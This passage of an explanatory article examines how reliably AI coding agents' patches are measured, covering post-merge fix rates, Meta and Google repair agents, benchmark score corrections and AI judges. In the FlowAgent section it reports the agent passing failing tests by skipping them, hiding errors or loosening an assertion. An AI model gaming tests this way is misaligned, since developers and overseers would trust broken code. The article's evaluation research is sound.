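In a comparison of agents and people within each repository, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges. *Odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, if 60 of 100 agent merges and 50 of 100 human merges needed a fix, the odds would be 60/40 = 1.5 for agents and 50/50 = 1 for people. The odds ratio would be 1.5, although an agent merge would be only 1.2 times as likely to need a fix.

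The two ratios are much closer when the event is rare. Here the within-repository ratio of probabilities is 1.59, so "about 1.6 times as likely" is a fair reading. The difference in the table is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be small or more than twofold. Nearly all of the 74 fixes concern Codex and Devin, because the cut-off date left only four Cursor merges and no verified fixes for Copilot. The result is therefore weak evidence about the other agents, or about any agent released since mid-2025.

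A higher rate of fixes also doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of bugs. People may give agents different kinds of work, and a team that uses agents heavily may fix faults sooner, so more of its fixes would fall within the 30-day window.

### Who wrote the fixes

The agent that wrote the original patch also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to merged agent patches. People opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened 3.0%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to merged human patches.

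Who opened the fixes varied by agent. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own merged patches, while people opened 38% of the fixes to Codex's. Agents wrote every commit in 76% of the pull requests that agents opened as fixes. This figure leaves out Codex because it doesn't sign its commits.

Agents write most of the fixes to their own merged patches, but these figures don't show who noticed the faults. A developer may have found the bug, worked out the cause and told the agent what to change, and none of that would appear in the commit history.

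### Reverts and traced bugs

Other measures are more favorable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used a larger part of the same dataset and looked for reverts, commits that undo an earlier change, in the 90 days after each merge. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. The other three agents showed no detectable difference from people.

Kraishan looked for revert messages among later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so some of the reverts may have undone a different change. The agents' pull requests also came from many repositories besides the 810 that both groups shared. If the additional repositories were less active, they would have had fewer reverts no matter who wrote the code. The within-repository comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem.

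*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used an algorithm to trace bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the faulty lines, and linked a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's to bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that when a person fixed a bug in a file, the last change before the fix was AI-written less often than AI's share of commits would predict. But the census counted only bugs that people fixed, and in the follow-up study people opened only about a quarter of the fixes to agents' merged patches. The census could therefore miss most of the bugs that agents introduce.

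All of these comparisons include only merged patches, so they leave out the ones the project rejected. Suppose agents and people each open 100 pull requests, and 30 of the agents' and 10 of the people's are wrong. If reviewers reject 27 of the agents' wrong patches and 7 of the people's, and merge everything else, 3 wrong patches remain in each group. The error rates after merging would be 4.1% for agents and 3.2% for people, even though the agents were wrong three times as often.

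*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-generated changes were reverted less often than human ones, but reviewers had raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the code.

These measures also can't count bugs that nobody has found. CodeStory's faulty SymPy patch, for example, could have stayed in the library for years before anyone ran into the problem.

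### From failing test to engineer at Meta

Meta's repair agent starts when a test fails in code that is already part of the company's main codebase. Maddila and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. A bot collects the error message, searches recent changes for the one that broke the test and assigns the problem to an engineer.
2. The agent reproduces the failure and edits the code, using test results and automatic code checks to revise its patch.
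3. The system confirms that the failing test now passes.
4. An AI judge discards patches that it thinks an engineer would find unacceptable.
5. Meta's wider automatic tests run on the patch.
6. An engineer receives the patch with the test results and a record of the agent's steps, and decides whether to accept it.

Between February and April 2025, the agent sent out 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them (81%) and merged 405 (25.5% of all patches and 31.5% of those reviewed). Maddila and colleagues credit the validation steps and the judge with catching poor patches, but they don't report how many the judge discarded or what the acceptance rate would have been without it. On Meta's 244-patch benchmark, the judge had let through most of the unacceptable patches.

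The other 1,184 patches weren't all wrong. Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 of the engineers' comments by theme. In 47 of them, engineers said that the test had already been fixed or was unreliable, so the team had the agent confirm that a test still fails before starting work. Another 19 comments were about partly correct patches that were still useful, for example because they showed an engineer where the fault was.

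Some patches were not merged because no suitable reviewer looked at them. *WhatsCode* (2025), an account of AI-written changes at WhatsApp, reports high merge rates for two kinds of fix that had a dedicated review team. A third kind went to code owners across the organisation, who ignored more of the changes, and its merge rate was lower.

Rejections in public projects are just as hard to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests by agents:

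| Reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's report that the change didn't work | 126 (35.7%) |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or an inactive pull request | 110 (31.2%) |
| No visible reason | 117 (33.1%) |

Some of the unexplained rejections were probably agent failures too, so the true share of rejections due to the agent may be well above 36%. Acceptance also depends on factors outside the patch. In *Merged, Not Measured*, a project's earlier merge rate and the agent's track record helped more in predicting whether a fix would merge than any group of features describing the fix's content.

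### Filtering bugs and patches at Google

Google has tried to show developers fewer bad patches by filtering bugs as well as patches. In *Abstain and Validate* (2025), Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues tested a filter for each on Passerine, the repair agent from the earlier Google study. The bug filter uses only the bug report to predict whether the agent is likely to succeed, and the agent attempts only the bugs that pass.

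The second filter checks the finished patch. It runs existing tests, then has a model write a specification for the fix from the bug report and the original code. The model doesn't see the developers' fix. A second call to the model compares the patch with the specification and gives a verdict and a confidence score.

On 174 bugs reported by people, stricter filtering left fewer bugs but better patches:

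| Filters | Bugs with a patch left to show | Chance that a patch passes the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug filter | 39 | 21% |
| Bug filter and patches judged correct | 33 | 29% |
| Bug filter and patches scoring in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
| Bug filter and patches scoring in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

These results come from an offline test, not from developers' decisions, and the 53% is imprecise because only 12 bugs remained.

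The filters also discard good patches. Averaged across bugs, a patch that passed the hidden test had a 54% chance of getting through the patch filter's yes-or-no check. With the top-tenth cut-off, the chance fell to 16%.

In one case, the patch filter accepted a patch that changed too much. According to the bug report, an amount should have appeared without decimals in a particular situation. The developers made the format an option and changed it only where needed, but the agent removed the decimals everywhere. The model's specification also failed to limit the change to that situation, so the filter didn't catch the mistake.

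Cambronero and colleagues also tested the patch filter against human judgements. For 198 crashes in Java code from a live deployment, its strictest setting raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. Code owners judged some patches and the researchers judged the rest.

The gain was smaller for 50 bugs reported by Google's sanitizers, where the strictest setting raised the share of acceptable patches from 50% to 62%. It gave no meaningful improvement for data races or uninitialised values, which made up 30 of the 50 bugs. Every patch had already passed a test that reproduced the bug, and the researchers suspect this makes the patches harder for the model to tell apart.

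### Fixes offered while the developer is still working

A newer Google agent, FlowAgent, repairs tests that fail on a change before its author submits it. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, had three experienced developers assess its fixes for 195 failures, and they judged 131 (67%) correct. After the launch in October 2025, far fewer fixes ended up in use:

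| Stage | Changes |
|---|---|
| FlowAgent posted a fix | 295,508 |
| A developer opened it | 65,069 (22% of those posted) |
| A developer applied it | 28,554 (44% of those opened) |

Developers thus applied a fix on about 10% of the changes where FlowAgent posted one. That figure isn't comparable with Meta's 25.5%, because FlowAgent's users were still editing the code and could often repair the test themselves. Some said the fix was right but arrived after they had started their own, and others typed FlowAgent's fix in by hand. Applying a fix also doesn't merge it. The fix is added to the developer's unfinished change, which may still need revision before it merges.

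FlowAgent checks that the tests pass before it posts a fix, but it can achieve this by weakening them. In one example, it marked the failing test to be skipped, and in another it wrapped the check in code that hides the error. A third fix was close to right:

```java
// The failing check
assertThat(billSender.getTotalMessages()).isEqualTo(2);

// FlowAgent's fix
assertThat(billSender.getTotalMessages()).isGreaterThan(2);

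// What the developer wanted
assertThat(billSender.getTotalMessages()).isEqualTo(3);
```

FlowAgent's version passes when the program sends three messages, but it would also pass if a later bug made the program send 300. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step to catch fixes that remove tests or undo the developer's change. This third fix does neither, so the new step might not catch it.

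## How the corrections change reported success rates

A resolve rate counts some wrong patches as successes and some right ones as failures. To correct it, researchers have to estimate how many passing patches and how many failing patches are right.

### The basic correction

The two estimates combine like this:

correct share = pass rate × share of passing patches that are correct + fail rate × share of failing patches that are correct

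Suppose an agent passes the tests on 70% of issues, 80% of its passing patches are correct, and so are 5% of its failing ones. Then

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.56 + 0.015 = 0.575

The agent correctly solves 57.5% of the issues, 12.5 percentage points below its reported score of 70%. That score includes 14 points from wrong patches that passed the tests and leaves out 1.5 points from correct patches that failed. The two errors would cancel only if 47% of the failing patches were correct.

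Most studies estimate only one of the two shares. Wang and colleagues examined passing patches, so their correction can only lower a score, while Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests that patches had failed, which can only raise it.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, although it found a valid one on 1 of the 27 issues it checked. About 43% of the attempts in its study failed the tests. If 1 in 27 of those were valid, the average merge rate would rise by about 1.6 points, or 2.3 points after METR's adjustment for how often maintainers reject human fixes. But with only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19% from sampling error alone. That would add about 12 points after the adjustment and halve METR's 24-point gap.

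### The size of each correction

| Study | Work re-examined | Standard | Change in score or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 passing patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4, full SWE-bench | Correct when read next to the reference fix | 10.9% to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches by three agents, SWE-bench Verified | Passes all the developers' tests; then also not certainly wrong on inspection | Down 4.5 points on average; then 6.4 |
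| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 45 agents on Verified, December 2024 | Passes generated tests, with the log-reading errors repaired | Leader from 55.0% to 53.6%; 11 ranks change |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | Top 30 agents on Verified, December 2025 | Passes a larger set of generated tests | Down 14.6 points on average; leader from 78.8% to 62.2% and from 1st to 5th |
| Rondon and colleagues | Passing patches for 78 bugs reported by people at Google | Equivalent to the developers' fix | 25.6% to 17.9% of bugs |
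| Chong and colleagues | GPT-4o's versions of 212 changes to C projects | Correct on inspection | 58% to 33% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7's patches for 112 security bugs | Passes the maintainers' tests as well as stopping the crash | 90.2% to 60.7% |
| METR | Five models' patches for 95 Verified issues | A maintainer would merge it, relative to human fixes | Down 24.2 points on average |
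| Aggarwal and Hu | Failing patches by the top 30 entries on Verified | Passes loosened tests | Up by as much as 9 points for the median entry |
| OpenAI | 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | The tests match the instructions | No new scores; about 30% of tasks flawed |

The average of these changes would mean very little, because some rows measure correctness, METR's measures whether a maintainer would merge the patch, and Rondon and colleagues required equivalence to one particular fix. The drops can't be added together either, because the corrections often exclude the same patches. A patch that breaks another feature might fail the developers' other tests, fail SWE-ABS's tests and be rejected by a maintainer, so adding the three corrections would count it three times.

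The size of a correction also depends on how researchers treated doubtful cases and how hard they looked for wrong patches. If Wang and colleagues had rejected every patch that behaved differently from the reference fix, success rates would have fallen by an average of 17.3 points instead of 6.4. In SWE-ABS, GPT-5's first set of tests lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points. Adding tests for uncovered lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding tests based on deliberately wrong patches increased it to 14.6.

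The size of the drop also depends on which model writes the tests. Yu and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on 50 randomly chosen tasks, once with GPT-5 and once with GLM-4.7, an open model. Each run found weak tests on 31 tasks, but scores fell by 19.4 points with GPT-5's tests and 15.9 with GLM-4.7's.

### Why a past correction doesn't fit a new agent

Applying one of these corrections to a new agent's score does not measure that agent's success rate, and the result depends on which correction is used. For an agent that passes the tests on 95% of SWE-bench Verified, subtracting SWE-ABS's average fall gives 80%. Removing a fifth of its passing patches, the share SWE-ABS rejected, gives 76%, and subtracting METR's gap gives 71%. The first two corrections come from the same study.

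The studies also show that agents with similar scores can lose quite different amounts, so subtracting the same average from every score can leave the agents in the wrong order. Agents from Atlassian and EPAM were tied at 76.8% until SWE-ABS's tests lowered Atlassian's score to 61.2% and EPAM's to 63.8%. When scores are close, a few patches can decide the ranking. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left them tied at the top of UTBoost's corrected leaderboard.

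Larger gaps can also shrink. In Wang and colleagues' study, removing every patch that behaved differently from the reference fix cut LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 2.2. Many of those patches may be correct, so the smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate.

Changes in rank can be misleading in a different way, because an agent that starts near the top has less room to rise. In their conference slides, Yu and colleagues credit Bloop with the "most robust patches" because it rose 11 places, more than any other agent. But Bloop lost 11.6 points, while Sonar's agent, which started in 8th place, lost only 10.8.

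There is a further problem even if the tests never change. The share of passing patches that are correct depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a test suite accepts 95% of right patches and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues it really solves | 40% | 80% |
| Issues on which it passes the tests | 56% | 82% |
| Share of its passing patches that are correct | 68% | 93% |
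| Overstatement in its score | 16 points | 2 points |

Applying the 68% measured on the weaker agent to the stronger one would give a solve rate of about 56%, when the true rate is 80%. In practice, the stronger agent's mistakes may be subtler and pass the tests more than 30% of the time, which would make its score less accurate than the table shows. Finding out requires checking the stronger agent's own patches. Anyone can do part of this by running the public SWE-ABS tests, but METR's correction needs new reviews.

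### Correcting a judge's score

A team that uses an AI judge instead of tests has a similar problem, because the judge accepts some wrong patches and rejects some right ones. The standard remedy comes from medicine. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it works the same way for patches:

true success = (judged rate − false-acceptance rate) / (true-acceptance rate − false-acceptance rate)

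The true-acceptance rate is the share of right patches that the judge accepts. Suppose a team labels an old agent's patches and finds a false-acceptance rate of 40% and a true-acceptance rate of 80%. A new agent really solves 60% of the issues. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it accepts

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.64

of the new agent's patches, and the formula recovers the right answer, (0.64 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.60.

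METR's adjustment for its human baseline is a special case of this formula, with a true-acceptance rate of 68% and a false-acceptance rate of zero.

The formula fails when the judge's error rates change with the agent. Suppose the judge accepts 50% of the new agent's wrong patches instead of 40%, perhaps because they look more convincing. It then accepts 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 68% of all the patches. Still using the old rates, the team corrects this to (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 70%. The true rate is 60%, so the correction increases the error from 8 points to 10.

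Teams usually care more about whether the new agent is better than the old one. The next table keeps the new agent's true success rate at 60% and varies the old agent's. It assumes the team knows the old agent's true success rate from its labels.

| Old agent's true success | True improvement | Improvement according to the judge | Improvement after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 points | 4 points | 10 points |
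| 40% | 20 points | 12 points | 30 points |
| 30% | 30 points | 16 points | 40 points |

The corrected estimate of the improvement is always 10 points too high. The uncorrected estimate is also too high when the agents are equally good, but it is too low when the improvement is large, because a judge that often confuses right and wrong patches makes any two agents look more alike. With these rates, the correction makes the estimate more accurate if the new agent is more than about 23 points better than the old one, and less accurate if the improvement is smaller.

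The 10 points come from a general result in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. The change in the judge's error rates added 4 points to the new agent's judged score, and the formula divides those 4 points by the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong patches (80% − 40% = 0.40), which gives 10. The worse the judge is at telling right patches from wrong ones, the smaller the gap and the larger the error.

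### Reusing an old calibration in practice

Li tested this on the 20 pairs of successive agent versions, again treating test results as the truth. For each pair, Li measured a judge's error rates on the old version's patches and used them to correct its score for the new version. Across the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the correction raised the mean error in the estimated improvement from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

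| Judge | Mean error without correction | Mean error with the old version's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of them it produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li replaced with the nearest possible value. The judges' median gaps between true and false acceptance rates were only 0.19 to 0.38 on these pairs, so the formula multiplied the errors by roughly three to five.

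Some of this is ordinary sampling noise, which the formula also magnifies. To measure how much, Li applied the correction to verdicts shuffled among agents, which removes any favouritism. The correction still increased the error by a factor of 1.7 on average. With the real verdicts, it increased the error by a factor of about five, more than in any of 200 shuffles, so most of the harm comes from judges treating versions differently.

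Results for other judges and tasks were less extreme. The error for Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only part of the sample, rose from 3.5 points to 5.2. Li also used AgentRewardBench, in which human experts labelled 1,106 attempts by four web-browsing agents. Reusing one agent's calibration for another raised the mean error there from 4.3 points to 6.7. Because these labels came from people, the increase shows that the problem isn't caused only by treating test results as the truth.

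A judge's errors can depend on an agent's habits, as results from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench show. Agents in τ-bench help simulated customers by changing database records, and they succeed if the database ends up correct. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by this measure, but nearly 18 points higher when GPT-6 Sol judged success. The rules prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this about seven times per successful conversation, while GPT-4o rarely did. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in almost a third of the successful Claude conversations it rejected, and in none of the successful GPT-4o conversations it rejected.

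Li notes that the judge wasn't necessarily wrong, since Claude did break the rule. But error rates measured on GPT-4o wouldn't reflect how the judge treats this habit. A coding judge that penalized long patches could cause the same problem if one agent wrote longer patches than another.

Some teams regularly recheck their judge on a fixed set of old labelled outputs. This shows whether the judge has changed, which is useful when a provider updates a model without notice. The check can't show whether a new agent's patches are harder to judge, because the set doesn't include any of them.

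### Release decisions from judge scores alone

The uncorrected judges did better, but some of their decisions still differed from those based on test results. Li called a new version better only if the 95% interval for its improvement was entirely above zero. By this rule, the tests were inconclusive in 33 of the 60 comparisons, and the judges found an improvement in 8 of those. The new version did score higher on the tests in 6 of the 8, so the judges were mostly overconfident rather than wrong about which version was better.

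A judge with no favouritism would probably have disagreed with the tests more often. In Li's shuffled verdicts, about a third of the decisions differed from the tests' decisions, compared with 18% in the real verdicts. A likely reason is that an imperfect judge makes all differences look smaller and so misses real improvements, while leniency towards stronger agents makes improvements look bigger. The two errors partly cancel in these 20 pairs, but a team can't count on that for its next release.

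### Auditing the patches being compared

The alternative is to check a random sample of both agents' current patches:

1. Draw tasks at random from the benchmark.
2. Obtain a trusted verdict on each agent's patch for every task in the sample.
3. Score each task +1 if only the new agent succeeded, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average is the estimated improvement.

The judge's errors can't bias this estimate because it doesn't use the judge. But the judge can still help, since it can cheaply score every task, including the ones outside the sample. A method called *prediction-powered inference* combines the two:

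estimate = improvement on the audited tasks + weight × (judged improvement on all tasks − judged improvement on the audited tasks)

Suppose an audit of 100 tasks finds an improvement of 3 points. The judge's scores show an improvement of 10 points on those tasks but 8 points on the whole benchmark. This suggests that the sample happened to favour the new agent slightly, so the estimate should come down. If the judge's correction has a weight of 1, the estimate becomes 3 + (8 − 10) = 1 point. With a weight of 0.3 it becomes 2.4 points, and with a weight of 0 it stays at 3.

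Any fixed weight gives the right answer on average, however biased the judge is, because the judge's average score on a random sample differs from its average on all the tasks only by chance. The weight affects only how precise the estimate is. A version of the method called PPI++ chooses the weight from the data, giving a judge less influence if its verdicts track the trusted ones poorly.

Li simulated audits of this kind on the 20 version pairs. With 80 audited tasks, the average 95% intervals were:

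| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Audit alone | 14.9 points |
| Audit and judge, weight fixed at 1 | 19.8 points |
| Audit and judge, weight chosen by PPI++ | 14.2 points |

The judge made the interval only about 5% narrower, and trusting it fully made the interval wider. Li estimates that, at best, auditing 80 tasks with a judge is as precise as auditing about 87 without one. Devoting more of the audit to tasks where the judge found a difference between the two versions didn't help either, and the interval was 15.0 points wide. On the web-browsing agents with expert labels, PPI++ narrowed the interval somewhat more, by 13%.

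The judges save few labels because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only tasks where their results differ help show which version is better, and the judges were poor at recognising those differences. The median correlation between the judged and real differences was 0.21. With a correlation of ρ, a judge multiplies the value of each label by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), which is about 1.05 when ρ is 0.21.

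With only 20 audited tasks, the 95% PPI++ intervals contained the true difference 89.5% of the time, because 20 tasks are too few to choose the weight reliably. Li suggests auditing at least roughly 40.

Even 80 tasks are too few to settle most close comparisons. An interval 14 points wide extends about 7 points either way, and half of the 20 version pairs differed by less than 5 points in test score. Li considers a case where the true improvement is 5 points and the agents' results differ on a quarter of the tasks. An audit would need to cover 217 of the benchmark's 300 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, or 202 with a judge as good as those on the web-browsing tasks. With the correlation of 0.21 from the coding tasks, the same formula gives about 214, three fewer than without a judge.

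To find out which agent will do better on future tasks, and not just on this benchmark, the team would need 778 tasks without a judge. A benchmark of 300 or 500 tasks is too small to show which of two agents this close is better.

### An audit of correctness

Li's coding experiments used test results as the trusted verdicts. An audit based on them can show that a judge has exaggerated an improvement in test scores, but it counts wrong patches that pass the tests as successes. The tests had already graded every task, so Li sampled tasks only to simulate a situation where labels are scarce.

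Labels of patch correctness are scarce because people have to supply them. The audit of 217 tasks would require reviewing 434 patches, two for each task. In their entire study, METR's maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from five models.

The reviewers should see failing patches as well as passing ones, since the basic correction needs both shares. They also need a common rubric, because a PPI++ interval doesn't account for mistakes in the labels it treats as true. In the Google study by Shi and colleagues, people agreed poorly about the same patches until they shared a rubric.

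In an audit like this, test results could replace the judge's verdicts as the measure available for every task. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 70% of a benchmark's 500 tasks. In a random sample of 100 tasks, it passes on 72, and reviewers find 60 of its patches correct. With a weight of 1, its estimated true success rate is 60 + (70 − 72) = 58%. This should save more labels than the judges did if test results predict correctness better than the judges predicted test results. That seems likely, but nobody appears to have measured it on a sample that includes both passing and failing patches.
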